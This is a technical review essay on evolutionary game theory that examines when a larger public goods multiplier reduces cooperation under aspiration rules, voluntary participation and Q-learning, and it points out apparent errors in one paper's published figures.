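A larger r might still harm cooperation overall if it widened defectors' leads in enough places, as it did next to the lone cooperator. In Wang and Su's theory, which applies when payoffs influence copying only slightly, the extra benefit that cooperators receive over neighbouring defectors, per unit of r, does not depend on r. A larger r could therefore harm cooperation only if this extra benefit were negative, that is, if defectors on average had more cooperative company than the cooperators next to them. In Wang and Su's survey of small networks, it is zero on the fully connected ones and positive on all the others. There is no equally general result for strong selection, where payoffs also reshape the arrangement of players, but in simulations by Helbing and colleagues, cooperators also do better as r rises, first surviving and then taking over.

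Raising rewards can reduce contributions even when only contributors receive them. Padget, Radford and Higginson (2026), in *Reward inequity can promote both public goods production and free riding*, modelled animals such as dwarf mongooses, which take turns watching for predators and later receive grooming from the rest of the group. Only the guard is groomed, and each additional unit of grooming is worth less than the one before. The cost of standing guard rises faster the longer an animal watches. Raising the reward rate at first increases effort, but beyond a point the guard can get most of the benefit of grooming from a short watch, and contributions fall.

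In the public goods game, r multiplies a benefit that everyone shares. Each unit contributed returns r/G to its contributor no matter how large the pool already is, so the incentive to contribute does not weaken as the pool grows.

### What the erosion claim needs

Cooperation can fall at high r only if the model contains something the standard game lacks. One possibility is that a contribution strengthens the players with whom the contributor competes for sites. In Shimao and Nakamaru's *Strict or Graduated Punishment?* (2013), for example, players with low scores are more likely to die, and a neighbour's offspring fills the empty site. A player can then benefit from lowering a neighbour's score, even if doing so lowers its own, and can be disadvantaged by raising it.

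A larger multiplier can erode cooperation by helping one kind of cooperator displace another. In *Cooperation and competition between pair and multi-player social games in spatial populations*, Szolnoki and Chen (2021) let players on a square lattice choose between the group game and separate two-player games with each neighbour. The payoffs of the two-player games did not depend on r, and players could copy a neighbour's preferred game as well as its strategy. In one set of runs, both kinds of cooperators and both kinds of defectors coexisted for r between 3.57 and 3.92, but at slightly higher r everybody defected. The larger multiplier had helped cooperators in the group game crowd out cooperators in the pair games, but the group-game cooperators could not withstand defectors by themselves until r exceeded 4.33. Szolnoki and Chen had scaled down the group game's payoffs to make the two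 games comparable.

Some models let players opt out of the game as loners, who take a fixed income. Since that income does not grow with the multiplier r, a larger r changes how attractive it is to take part, for free riders as well as for contributors. In *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) modeled players who learn from their own past rewards. They found that cooperators became rarer and defectors more common as r rose from 2.13 to 2.50, but only when players could opt out.

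The remaining possibility is that players care about the absolute size of their payoffs, but this alone does not guarantee that cooperation declines as r increases. EvoLudo, Hauert's website of interactive simulations, includes an ecological version of the game in which payoffs also determine population size. As r increases in that version, the outcome changes from extinction to coexistence, and then to cooperation.

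Cooperation can decline as r rises if players stop looking for something better once they earn enough. Suppose that players in a group of five are content with a payoff of 2. A free rider then needs four contributors in its group to be content at r = 3, but only two at r = 5. A contributor also becomes easier to satisfy, needing five contributors, including itself, at r = 3 and three at r = 5. Whether cooperation gains or loses depends on whether contributors or free riders more often keep their strategy because they are content, and on what the discontented players do. Liu and colleagues found that cooperation peaked at a moderate r in a model of this type.

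## Players who are content once their payoff is good enough

In the standard game, a player compares itself with its neighbours regardless of how much it earns. Aspiration models also give each player an aspiration, which is the payoff it regards as good enough, and a player that reaches it tends to keep its strategy.

The models differ in what a dissatisfied player does. Under win-stay-lose-shift, it switches to the other strategy, whatever its neighbours do or earn. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* presents this as a rule for players who cannot observe other players' payoffs. Under win-stay-lose-learn, the rule studied in *Win-Stay-Lose-Learn Promotes Cooperation in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, a dissatisfied player looks at a neighbour and may copy its strategy, while a satisfied player keeps its own without looking. If aspirations are so high that nobody is ever satisfied,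 win-stay-lose-learn becomes ordinary imitation.

Most versions of win-stay-lose-shift include some noise. A player with payoff P and aspiration a switches with probability

W = 1 / (1 + exp[(P − a) / K])

This is the formula for Fermi imitation with the aspiration in place of the neighbour's payoff. A player that earns exactly its aspiration switches with probability one half. A player can adopt a strategy that none of its neighbours use, so neither strategy dies out permanently.

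Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *The Cooperation Ceiling*, call rules of this kind intrinsic, because a player judges its payoff against its own standard, and call imitation extrinsic. They prove that cooperation under extrinsic rules has an upper limit in well-mixed populations. They also show that aspiration rules can exceed this limit, so aspirations can support cooperation as well as undermine it.

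### Aspirations in a well-mixed population

In a steady state, as many cooperators become defectors as the reverse. If x is the cooperation level, W_DC the average probability that a defector switches and W_CD the average probability that a cooperator does, then (1 − x)W_DC = xW_CD, which gives

x = W_DC / (W_DC + W_CD)

*Satisfied-defect, unsatisfied-cooperate* (Lim and Wittek, 2018) uses this formula for an infinite population. The level of cooperation depends only on the ratio of the two switching probabilities. If a larger r makes both cooperators and defectors less likely to switch, cooperation falls when the defectors' probability shrinks by the larger factor.

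When payoffs have only a slight influence on switching, there is no such fall. Du, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations*, found that the aspiration then drops out of the result, and that cooperators make up more than half the population only if r exceeds the group size G. Lim and Wittek's approximation for large K, applied to the public goods game, gives

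x ≈ 1/2 + (r/G − 1) / (8K)

which rises steadily with r.

With less noise, the aspiration matters. Du and colleagues report that a very high aspiration keeps everyone dissatisfied and switching, so cooperation settles at one half. A low aspiration favours defectors, because cooperators earn less and switch more often. Raising r at a fixed aspiration brings payoffs closer to the aspiration, much as lowering the aspiration would, but it also increases what contributors get back. The table shows the combined effect in a large well-mixed population with groups of five, an aspiration of 1.5 and K = 0.1, when players judge their average payoff against the aspiration.

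| Multiplier r | Cooperation level |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 4 | 44% |
| 4.5 | 41% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 5.5 | 73% |

At r = 2 no player's payoff comes near the aspiration, and players switch almost every time they get the chance. At r = 4 the average defector earns 1.40 and the average cooperator 1.20. The defector is close enough to its aspiration to keep its strategy about a quarter of the time, while the cooperator switches 95% of the time. Above r = 5 cooperators earn more than defectors and are more content. A larger r therefore reduces cooperation over part of the range even without a network, although here cooperation dips and then recovers instead of peaking.

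A different response to satisfaction reverses the usual effect of r altogether. Lim and Wittek also studied players who defect when satisfied and cooperate when dissatisfied, on the reasoning that a satisfied cooperator could save the cost of cooperating and still reach its aspiration. They analysed a two-player game. For the public goods game, their approximation gives

x ≈ 1/2 + (2a + 1 − r) / (8K)

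so every increase in r lowers cooperation. Under this rule the discontented do the contributing, and a larger r leaves fewer of them.

### The peak on networks

Liu and colleagues found the peak in cooperation at a fixed aspiration, in a spatial version of the game where a player's probability of changing strategy depends on the difference between their payoff and their aspiration. They explain the peak by comparing the probabilities that cooperators become defectors and that defectors become cooperators. By the balance formula, raising r beyond the peak must reduce defectors' probability of switching by a larger proportion than cooperators'.

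Liu and Jia had earlier coauthored *Emergence of cooperation in spatial public goods game with conditional participation* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2013), which made interaction depend on aspirations and also found that cooperation did not rise steadily with r. When aspirations were high, however, a larger r turned complete defection into complete cooperation, and cooperators and defectors hardly ever coexisted in between. Near the switch, a finite population could end in either state by chance.

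Many more models have an optimal aspiration than an optimal r. *Effects of aspiration on public cooperation in structured populations* (Yang, Rong and colleagues, 2012) used win-stay-lose-shift without noise on a square lattice and a scale-free network. At small r, cooperation rose to one half as aspirations increased, while at large r an intermediate aspiration was best. In *Aspiration-induced reconnection in spatial public-goods game* (2011), players drop a neighbour whose group gives them too low a payoff and link to a random player instead. An intermediate aspiration also promotes cooperation best in this model. Neither finding implies that raising r at a given aspiration reduces cooperation.

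Yang and colleagues also saw cooperation swing back and forth at certain combinations of r and aspiration level. Win-stay-lose-shift can easily produce this if all players update at once, because in every round when nobody reaches the aspiration level, all cooperators become defectors and all defectors become cooperators.

### Lu, Zhu and Dai's model

Lu, Zhu and Dai (2023), in *Willingness intensity and co-evolution of decision rationality depending on aspiration enhance cooperation*, compared the two responses to disappointment in a single model. They placed 10,000 players on a 100 by 100 square lattice, half of them initially cooperators. A player's payoff comes only from the group it hosts, so with n cooperating neighbours a defector earns rn/5 and a cooperator r(n + 1)/5 − 1. Every player has the same aspiration, 5A, where A is between 0 and 1 and fixed throughout the run.

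After each round a player's willingness to change is

w = tanh(5A − P)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and equals 0 when a player's payoff matches its aspiration. Lu and colleagues keep the willingness to change, w, between 0 and 1, so w is 0 for a player that earns more than its aspiration. For a player whose payoff is 1 unit below its aspiration, w is 0.76.

Under win-stay-lose-shift, a player switches strategy with probability w times the Fermi formula for its payoff and aspiration. Under the imitation rule, the player picks one of its four neighbours at random and copies its strategy with probability w times the Fermi formula for the two payoffs. Each player has its own noise level K, which rises by 0.05 after each satisfying round and falls by 0.05 after each disappointing one, within a range from 0 to 2, so players who have been dissatisfied for a long time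 make few mistakes. All players update simultaneously, which Perc and colleagues warn may produce spurious results. Each run lasted 11,000 rounds, and the cooperation level is the average over the last 1,000.

When A = 0.5, a defector with two cooperating neighbours has an aspiration of 2.5. At r = 4 it earns 1.6, which is 0.9 below its aspiration. Its willingness to change is therefore 0.72, and if it has been dissatisfied for some time, it switches with about that probability in each round. At r = 7 the same defector earns 2.8, which exceeds its aspiration, so it never switches, even though it would earn 3.2 by contributing.

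The imitation rule also protects the defector. Suppose one of its cooperating neighbours has three cooperating neighbours of its own and so earns 4.6 at r = 7. Under ordinary Fermi imitation with K = 0.5, the defector would copy this neighbour in 97% of comparisons, but because it is satisfied, it makes no comparison. At r = 4 the neighbour earns only 2.2, but the defector is dissatisfied and would probably copy it.

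Satisfaction protects cooperators too, so defectors gain from it only if they reach the aspiration level about as easily as cooperators do. The next table gives the number of cooperating neighbours each kind of player needs to be content with A = 0.5, and the share of each kind that is discontented at the start, when each neighbour cooperates with probability one half.

| Multiplier r | Neighbours a cooperator needs | Neighbours a defector needs | Discontented cooperators at the start | Discontented defectors at the start |
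|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 94% | 94% |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 69% | 69% |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 31% | 69% |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 31% | 31% |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | 6% | 31% |
| 13 | 1 | 1 | 6% | 6% |

At r = 6, a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours is content but a defector with two cooperating neighbours is not, so defectors in mixed surroundings keep turning into cooperators while the cooperators do not change. Cooperators lose this advantage at r = 7 and regain a weaker form of it at r = 9, so the decline in cooperation need not be smooth. At r = 13 only one player in sixteen wants to change, so the cooperation level can move little from the one half at which the program started. Under this rule, a very large r mostly preserves the initial state, whatever it is.

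All the declines in this table occur above r = 5, where there is no longer a dilemma, so the contented defectors at r = 7 could earn more by cooperating. Lu and colleagues also use values above the group size (6, 7 and 8) to illustrate the harm from a larger r. Below r = 5, a cooperator needs at least as many cooperating neighbours as a defector does to be content, so cooperation can exceed one half only if cooperators cluster.

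### High aspirations and the effect of a larger r

Under win-stay-lose-shift, Lu and colleagues found that each r has its own best aspiration. Their figures for r = 6 match the number of neighbours that players need:

| Aspiration | Neighbours a cooperator needs | Neighbours a defector needs | Cooperation level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (A = 0.3) | 2 | 2 | 65.37% |
| 2.5 (A = 0.5) | 2 | 3 | 76.43% |
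| 3.5 (A = 0.7) | 3 | 3 | 91.71% |
| 4.5 (A = 0.9) | 4 | 4 | 51.49% |

With an aspiration of 1.5, many defectors are satisfied from the beginning. With 3.5, nearly everyone outside cooperative neighbourhoods is dissatisfied, and players stop switching only when at least three of their neighbours cooperate. With 4.5, even a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours is dissatisfied, so a single defector makes all its cooperating neighbours dissatisfied. Clusters of cooperators then break up as fast as they form, and the population is split about evenly between cooperators and defectors.

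Since a larger r makes any given aspiration easier to reach, its effect depends on where in the table a population starts. With A = 0.9, raising r from 6 to 7 lifts the payoff of a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours from 3.8 to 4.6, just above the aspiration of 4.5, while a defector with three still falls short at 4.2. Lu and colleagues report that cooperation then returns to a high level. With A = 0.5, the same increase removes the cooperators' advantage. Cooperators and defectors both need two cooperating neighbours to reach their aspiration, as they do at r = 6 with an aspiration of 1.5. Cooperation should then be closer to 65 or 70 per cent than to 76.

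This may explain why Lu and colleagues describe the effect of r in two ways. In one passage they conclude that a higher r does not help cooperation under either rule. Elsewhere they say that a higher r inhibits cooperation only under imitation, and that it helps under win-stay-lose-shift by allowing cooperation to survive higher aspirations. Both statements about win-stay-lose-shift can be true at different aspiration levels.

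For imitation, they argue, as the example suggests, that a larger r raises everyone's payoff and makes players less likely to change. For win-stay-lose-shift, they argue that payoffs improve but still fall short of the aspiration, so players keep switching frequently. That does not explain a decline, because a smaller shortfall should lead to less switching.

Imitation did better than win-stay-lose-shift at high aspirations and worse at low ones, and its advantage shrank as r grew. Dissatisfied imitators can still join a cluster of successful cooperators, whereas dissatisfied shifters abandon their current strategy. Lu and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of player and let the rules compete. At r = 6, imitators took over almost completely when A = 0.5, and shifters did so when A = 0.7. The mixed population cooperated more than either kind alone.

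### Errors in the published figures

Lu and colleagues report cooperation levels of 65.37 and 76.43 per cent twice, once for r = 7 and once for r = 6. r = 6 fits the payoffs better. In the first passage, cooperation stays nearly constant for A between 0.3 and 0.475 and then jumps. At r = 6, the number of cooperating neighbours a player needs to be content stays the same between A = 0.28 and A = 0.48, where defectors with two cooperating neighbours become discontented. At r = 7 this interval runs from 0.36 to 0.56, so there would be no reason for a jump near 0.475. The same passage also gives a level of 60.44 per cent at A = 0.35, where cooperation is supposed to be at least 65 per cent, and this discrepancy remains unexplained.

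Their formula for the cooperation level, 1 + W_CD/W_DC, must also be a misprint, since it can never be less than 1. The balance they start from gives the reciprocal, W_DC/(W_DC + W_CD). The error does not affect the simulations.

It is less clear whether satisfied players ever change strategy, because the model description gives the range of w as 0 to 1, but two figure captions give 0.1 to 1. A minimum of 0.1 better fits the limit's stated purpose, which is to keep players from getting stuck with a strategy. With that minimum, the contented defector at r = 7 would switch in almost 5 per cent of rounds, but contented cooperators would switch as well. At r = 6 and A = 0.7, a cooperator surrounded by cooperators would become a defector in about 3 per cent of rounds, and a defector in the same position would change back about equally often. That would hold cooperation near one half, far below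 the reported 91.71 per cent. The win-stay-lose-shift results at r = 6 therefore make sense only if w can fall to zero.

### Aspirations that rise with r

One objection to these models is that they keep the aspiration fixed as r rises. A player content with 2.5 when full cooperation yields 3 is still content with 2.5 when full cooperation yields 6. A fixed aspiration is reasonable if it stands for a need, such as the food an animal needs each day. It is harder to defend if it stands for what people expect to earn, because they would probably expect more when everybody earns more.

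Suppose instead that each player in Lu and colleagues' game aspires to half of what full cooperation pays, (r − 1)/2. At r = 6 this is 2.5, as before. At r = 4, a defector needs two cooperating neighbours to be content and a cooperator needs three. At r = 5 both need two, and at every r above 5 a cooperator needs two and a defector three. Raising r therefore makes cooperators easier to satisfy and defectors harder to satisfy, and contented defectors no longer become more common. The decline in cooperation above r = 5 depends on the aspiration being fixed.

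In other models, players' aspirations follow their own payoffs. The simplest case in *Evolutionary games on graphs* is the "Yesterday" strategy, in which a player repeats its last choice only if it earned at least as much as in the round before. A one-time increase in r would satisfy such a player for a single round, after which the higher income becomes the new standard. In *Coevolutionary dynamics of aspiration and strategy in spatial repeated public goods games*, Wu, Fu and Wang (2018) let aspirations evolve together with strategies, and players can base their choices on their neighbours' earlier actions.

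Amaral, Wardil and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic win-stay-lose-shift strategy with dynamic aspirations in evolutionary social dilemmas*, set each player's aspiration equal to the average payoff of its neighbours. Players on square lattices and scale-free networks played in pairs. Cooperators survived even when the reward for defecting was very large, and an approximate calculation for that case gave a population of about 21 per cent cooperators. The network had little effect on cooperation. As the reward for defecting grew, cooperation declined smoothly, without the sudden collapse seen under imitation.

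In that model, raising everyone's payoff equally does not affect satisfaction, because the standard rises by the same amount. Amaral and colleagues did not vary a public goods multiplier, but Zhang, Yang and Zhu used a similar neighbourhood standard and found that cooperation rose steadily with r.

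## Players who may stay out of the game

A loner's fixed income can act much like a fixed aspiration. In the voluntary public goods game, a player can cooperate, defect or stay out and take this income, σ. Those who take part share the pool among themselves. If a group contains n_C cooperators and n_D defectors,

- a cooperator earns r·n_C/(n_C + n_D) − 1
- a defector earns r·n_C/(n_C + n_D)
- a loner earns σ

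Modellers set the loner's payoff σ between 0 and r − 1, so that a loner earns more than a member of a group of defectors but less than a member of a group of cooperators. With the usual σ = 1, members of a fully cooperative group earn more than loners only if r is above 2.

Loners also shrink the group. A contributor's own return per unit contributed is r divided by the number of players who take part. At r = 3, this is 0.6 if five players take part but 1.5 if only two do, so in the smaller group a contributor gets back more than they put in.

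The three strategies beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors:

- Defectors beat cooperators. When nearly everyone cooperates, groups are full, and a defector shares a large pool without paying into it.
- Loners beat defectors. When nearly everyone defects, the pool is empty, and σ is better than nothing.
- Cooperators beat loners. When nearly everyone stays out, the few who take part meet in groups of two or three. If r is above 2, contributing pays in a group of two, and cooperators who meet each other earn r − 1, which is more than σ.

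Cooperators can earn more on average than defectors here, even though they earn less than the defectors in their own groups, which is another case of Simpson's paradox. *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games* was an early study of this cycle, and *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (2014) lists games with voluntary participation among the first in which such a cycle arose without the modeller building it in.

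### A larger multiplier supports more free riders

Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2001), in *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games*, solved the voluntary game for a large well-mixed population whose members imitate those who earn more. If r is 2 or less, cooperation appears in brief bursts, but the population always returns to loners. If r is between 2 and the group size G, the three strategies earn the same at one mix, and the population circles around that mix indefinitely.

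A short argument gives the proportion of cooperators in that mix. Loners earn σ, so everyone must earn σ. Each contribution costs 1 and adds r to the pool, so the participants' average income is r − 1 times the fraction of them who cooperate. Therefore

cooperators as a fraction of participants = σ/(r − 1)

A larger r always lowers this fraction. Each contribution is worth more, so free riders can earn σ with fewer contributors in the group, and more of them join until their income falls back to σ. The average over a full cycle equals the same fraction. Average income over a cycle is also σ for all three strategies, so raising r between 2 and G does not increase it.

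Cooperators' share of the whole population can still grow, because a larger r also draws loners into the game. Cooperators and defectors earn the same when the fraction of loners, z, satisfies

1 + (r − 1)z^(G−1) = (r/G)(1 − z^G)/(1 − z)

For groups of five and σ = 1, the two formulas give the following mixes.

| Multiplier r | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners | Cooperators among participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
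| 2.2 | 14.0% | 2.8% | 83.2% | 83% |
| 2.5 | 22.8% | 11.4% | 65.7% | 67% |
| 3 | 26.9% | 26.9% | 46.1% | 50% |
| 3.3 | 27.3% | 35.5% | 37.3% | 43% |
| 4 | 26.5% | 53.0% | 20.4% | 33% |
| 4.8 | 25.3% | 70.7% | 4.0% | 26% |

At the centre of the cycle, the cooperators' share peaks at about 27 per cent near r = 3.3, then slowly falls by only about two percentage points until r = 5, above which cooperators take over. *Volunteering in Public Goods games* (Hauert, 2003) also describes how raising r at first increases the cooperators' share, but beyond some point lowers it and mainly benefits defectors. So cooperation can peak at a moderate r even while the dilemma still exists. Averaged over a full cycle, the cooperators' share is lower, because much of the time the population consists almost entirely of loners.

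Lowering r raises the cooperators' share among participants, but it reduces their share of the population once r is below 3.3. Raising σ increases both shares. The equation for z does not contain σ, so a higher loner income turns defectors into cooperators and leaves the number of loners unchanged. At r = 3, raising σ from 1 to 1.5 increases cooperators from 27 to 40 per cent. Bousseyroux, Zérah and Benzaquen (2025), in *Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation*, simplify this result to the claim that a lower r or a higher σ promotes cooperation.

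Bousseyroux and colleagues also studied two populations whose members play together but imitate only within their own population. From many starting points, the cycles died out and the shares became stable. The overall proportions were the same as without this restriction, so cooperation was no more common.

### Loners on a lattice

On a lattice, loners let cooperators survive at much lower multipliers. Szabó and Hauert used the square lattice with groups of five, σ = 1 and Fermi imitation with K = 0.1, and added a small cost for changing strategy. Without loners, cooperators survived only above r = 4.526. With loners, the outcome depended on r as follows:

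- Below r = 2, only loners survived.
- Between 2 and 4.60, all three strategies coexisted. Cooperators spread into areas of loners, defectors into clusters of cooperators, and loners into areas of defectors, so waves of each strategy travelled across the grid.
- Above 4.60, loners died out, and the players were back in the compulsory game.

In the middle range, a larger r increased the cooperators' share only slightly. Just above r = 2, defectors were extremely rare, and cooperators and loners each made up about half of the population. By r = 4.60, loners had disappeared. Between these values, the cooperators' share stayed within narrow limits, so defectors must have replaced most of the loners. As in the well-mixed population, the higher return mostly increased the share of defectors.

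Simulations near r = 2 need very large grids. Defectors are so rare there that they can die out by chance, and cooperators, who earn more than loners, then take over the whole population.

The multiplier at which loners disappear depends on the updating rule and the neighbourhood. *Volunteering in Public Goods games* (Hauert, 2005) describes a simulation in which players had eight neighbours, formed random groups of five with them, and copied only neighbours who earned more. Loners disappeared at r = 3.01 and defectors at r = 3.68. *Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods Games in Different Geometries* (Hauert and Szabó, 2003) compares group sizes at σ = 0.8, again with players who never copied someone who earned less.

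| Group size | Cooperators survive above, without loners | Cooperators survive above, with loners | Loners die out above | Defectors die out above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 2.75 | 1.8 | 3.15 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 3.265 | 2.03 | 3.7 | 4.725 |

Loners lower the survival threshold by 0.6 in groups of five and by more than 1.2 in groups of nine. They do not change the multiplier at which defectors die out, because the loners have disappeared by then. The option to stay out does not always make players better off. When players on the square lattice met only in pairs, the average income fell below σ in the range where all three strategies coexisted, so the population would have earned more if everybody had stayed out.

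### Players who learn from their own rewards

In all these models, players copy each other. Zheng and colleagues instead used Q-learning, a standard algorithm in which a player estimates the value of each action from its own experience. Their players do not see what others earn.

The simulation had 10,000 players on a square lattice, each earning income only from the group it hosted, and σ was 1. In each round, every player went through these steps:

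1. It compares the numbers of cooperators and defectors among its four neighbours. There are three possible states: more cooperators, equal numbers, or more defectors. Loners count towards neither.
2. It looks up that state in its own table, which has one row for each state and one column for each action (contribute, defect or stay out). It takes the action with the highest value in the row. In 1 per cent of cases it picks an action at random instead, which lets it discover options it has stopped using.
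3. All players act at the same time. The player receives a payoff π and observes the new state s′ of its neighbourhood.
4. It updates the table entry for the state s and action a that it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[π + γ·max Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α, here 0.1, sets how far a single experience moves the entry. The last term is the highest value in the row for the new state, which is the player's estimate of what it can earn from then on. The discount factor γ, here 0.9, weights that estimate. An income of 1 in every future round is valued at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If an entry is 8, the payoff is 1.11 and the best value in the new row is 10, the entry becomes 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (1.11 + 9) = 8.21.

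The last term lets a player learn to forgo an immediate gain that tends to leave it in a worse neighbourhood. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) considers this concern for the future the main difference from imitation, but notes that experiments with people have not yet directly tested the basic assumptions of such models.

Zheng and colleagues compared three versions of the game and report the multiplier above which cooperators survive:

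| Version | Cooperators survive above |
|---|---|
| Fermi imitation, no loners | 4.59 |
| Q-learning, no loners | 3.29 |
| Q-learning with loners | 2.02 |

Without loners, Q-learning lowers the threshold because defectors learn that a neighbourhood full of defectors has low value. At r = 3.32, a player with one cooperating neighbour and three defecting ones earns 0.33 by contributing and 0.66 by defecting. But defecting tends to lead back to a neighbourhood with no cooperators, where a defector earns nothing. So the learned values of the two actions stay close, and the player sometimes contributes. Cooperators end up scattered over the grid rather than clustered.

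With loners, the threshold is almost as low as it can be, since below r = 2 even full cooperation earns less than staying out. At r = 2.11, loners spread first, because they earn the most in the random starting population, and defectors almost disappear. Cooperators then spread among the loners until the two are about equally common. This is easier because Zheng and colleagues assumed that a cooperator with no partners plays alone and earns r − 1, or 1.11, whereas Szabó and Hauert gave such a player only the loner's income.

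### The dip between 2.13 and 2.50

Without loners, cooperation among the Q-learners rises with r, as it does under imitation. With loners, it starts to rise once r exceeds 2.02, then falls between 2.13 and 2.50 while defection rises. Loners make up about half of the population throughout this window. Defectors never exceed about 20 per cent, so cooperation can fall by at most about 20 percentage points in the dip. Above 2.50, loners become fewer and cooperation rises again, and as r approaches 5 there is more cooperation than in the version without loners. The dip is limited to a narrow window near the bottom of the range, and a high multiplier does not erode cooperation in this model.

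Judging by the payoffs, a larger r could help defectors here by making defecting better than staying out. A loner earns 1, while a defector grouped with one cooperator and no other participants earns r/2, so defecting beats staying out once r exceeds 2. The next table gives the payoffs at the two ends of the window for several neighbourhoods, with loners as the remaining neighbours.

| Neighbours who take part | Contributing, r = 2.13 → 2.50 | Defecting, r = 2.13 → 2.50 |
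|---|---|---|
| 1 cooperator | 1.13 → 1.50 | 1.07 → 1.25 |
| 2 cooperators | 1.13 → 1.50 | 1.42 → 1.67 |
| 2 cooperators, 1 defector | 0.60 → 0.88 | 1.07 → 1.25 |
| 3 cooperators, 1 defector | 0.70 → 1.00 | 1.28 → 1.50 |
| 2 cooperators, 2 defectors | 0.28 → 0.50 | 0.85 → 1.00 |

The crossing at r = 2 cannot be the whole explanation. It occurs before the window begins, and next to a single cooperator, contributing is better still, because r − 1 is larger than r/2 when r is above 2. In any given neighbourhood, the three actions keep the same payoff ranking between r = 2 and r = 2.5, while the payoff from contributing rises relative to both alternatives. A larger r would therefore favour cooperation here too if the neighbours' behaviour stayed the same.

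The fall in cooperation must come from how players respond to each other. A larger r raises the payoff from defecting relative to staying out wherever there is a cooperator to exploit, so some players who would have stayed out may learn to defect. Contributors then earn less. At r = 2.13, a contributor with two cooperating neighbours and two loners earns 1.13, but only 0.60 if one of the loners becomes a defector.

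Zheng and colleagues give a related but more specific explanation. They argue that in the window, players waver between defecting and staying out, so their neighbours cannot predict what they will do. This makes estimates of future rewards unreliable, so players give more weight to immediate payoffs and cooperate less. Zheng and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence.

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that varied the discount factor, γ, which sets how much players value future payoffs. At three multipliers inside the window, cooperation peaked at an intermediate γ and fell when γ rose further. At r = 2.05 and r = 2.66, on either side of the window, cooperation kept rising with γ. Foresight therefore affects cooperation differently inside the window, but the experiment doesn't show that wavering is the reason.

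They also calculated how often staying out gives the highest immediate payoff, and found that this frequency is constant from r = 2.15 to r = 2.49. That could explain why the number of loners barely changes, but not why cooperators give way to defectors. According to the payoff formulas, the constant range runs from exactly r = 2 to r = 2.5, and cooperation is still rising near the start of it, between r = 2.02 and r = 2.13.

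In this window, the learned value of defecting rises above that of staying out, and the gap grows with r. This supports the idea that defecting becomes more tempting, but it fits poorly with hesitation, since a wider gap should make the choice easier. Zheng and colleagues also use the growing gap to explain why the wavering stops above r = 2.50.

Average Q-table values may be a poor guide to behaviour. *Exploring cooperative evolution with tunable payoff's loners using reinforcement learning* (2024), a separate study of Q-learners who could stay out, found that the averages did not match the strategies players actually used, because some players kept changing strategy and their values distorted the averages. This shows that such players can exist in a population where staying out is possible, but not that they cause a dip in cooperation.

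A direct test would count how often players switch between defecting and staying out, at multipliers inside and outside the window. Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, measured switching in a two-player game without loners, varying the number of neighbours instead of the payoffs. Players switched strategy in about 2 per cent of rounds when they had one neighbour and about 9 per cent when they had two. With three neighbours they switched even more often, and cooperation was at its highest. With twelve, cooperators went back to defecting after a single round. Frequent switching therefore doesn't always mean less cooperation, so a test in the voluntary game would also have to show that switching is linked to the dip.

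The recovery also has more than one possible explanation. At r = 2.5, a cooperator next to three cooperators and one defector starts to earn more than a loner, so cooperators can tolerate one defector among their neighbours. At the same multiplier, a defector next to two cooperators and two defectors also starts to earn more than a loner, which would favour defectors. The two thresholds coincide only because σ is 1. With σ = 0.8, the defectors' threshold would be r = 2 and the cooperators' would be r = 2.25, so simulations with a different loner income could show whether the recovery follows the cooperators' threshold.

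## Multipliers that depend on how many contribute

In both the standard and voluntary games, every group has the same multiplier r. In other models, each group has its own multiplier, which is often higher when more of its members contribute. Several of these models have an intermediate setting that is best for cooperation, but it is usually a setting other than r, such as how far the multiplier can vary or how many contributors a group needs. These results can be mistaken for evidence that a moderate r is best.

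### When defection stops being the best choice

Write r(n) for the multiplier in a group with n contributors. The pool is then worth n·r(n). If n of the other players contribute, one more contribution pays for itself when

(n + 1)·r(n + 1) − n·r(n) > G

With a constant multiplier the left side is simply r, so the condition is the familiar r > G. When the multiplier varies, the condition can hold for some values of n and fail for others. Hauert and McAvoy work this out for a multiplier that changes in a straight line from r(1), for a lone contributor, to r(G), for a full group. Their formulas give these outcomes in a large well-mixed population with groups of five:

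| r(1) | r(5) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 5.5 | Everyone cooperates |
| 8 | 5.5 | 60% cooperate |
| 4 | 4 | Everyone defects |
| 0.8 | 4 | Everyone cooperates if more than 66% do so at the start, otherwise everyone defects |

Every incomplete group has a higher multiplier in the second row than in the first, and cooperation is lower. The fifth contributor now raises the pool only from 24.5 to 27.5, so it gets back 0.6 of the unit it contributes. Every incomplete group has a lower multiplier in the fourth row than in the third, and full cooperation becomes stable. A member that stops contributing to a full group now lowers the multiplier as well as the pool. A larger multiplier can therefore erode cooperation if the increase goes to groups with free riders.

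In *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues, 2026), each further contribution adds δ times as much to the pool as the one before. As r rises, full defection stops being stable at the group size, r = G, for any δ, while full cooperation becomes stable at r = G/δ^(G−1). For groups of five and δ = 0.9, cooperators and defectors coexist between r = 5 and r = 7.6, and the cooperators' share grows with r. For δ = 1.1, full cooperation is stable from r = 3.4, but full defection is also stable below r = 5.

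Llabrés and colleagues also simulated a mixture of two-player games with falling returns and three-player games with rising ones. The results were close to the well-mixed case when every player played the same number of games. When a few hubs played very many games, cooperation spread at a lower r, especially if the first cooperators were hubs.

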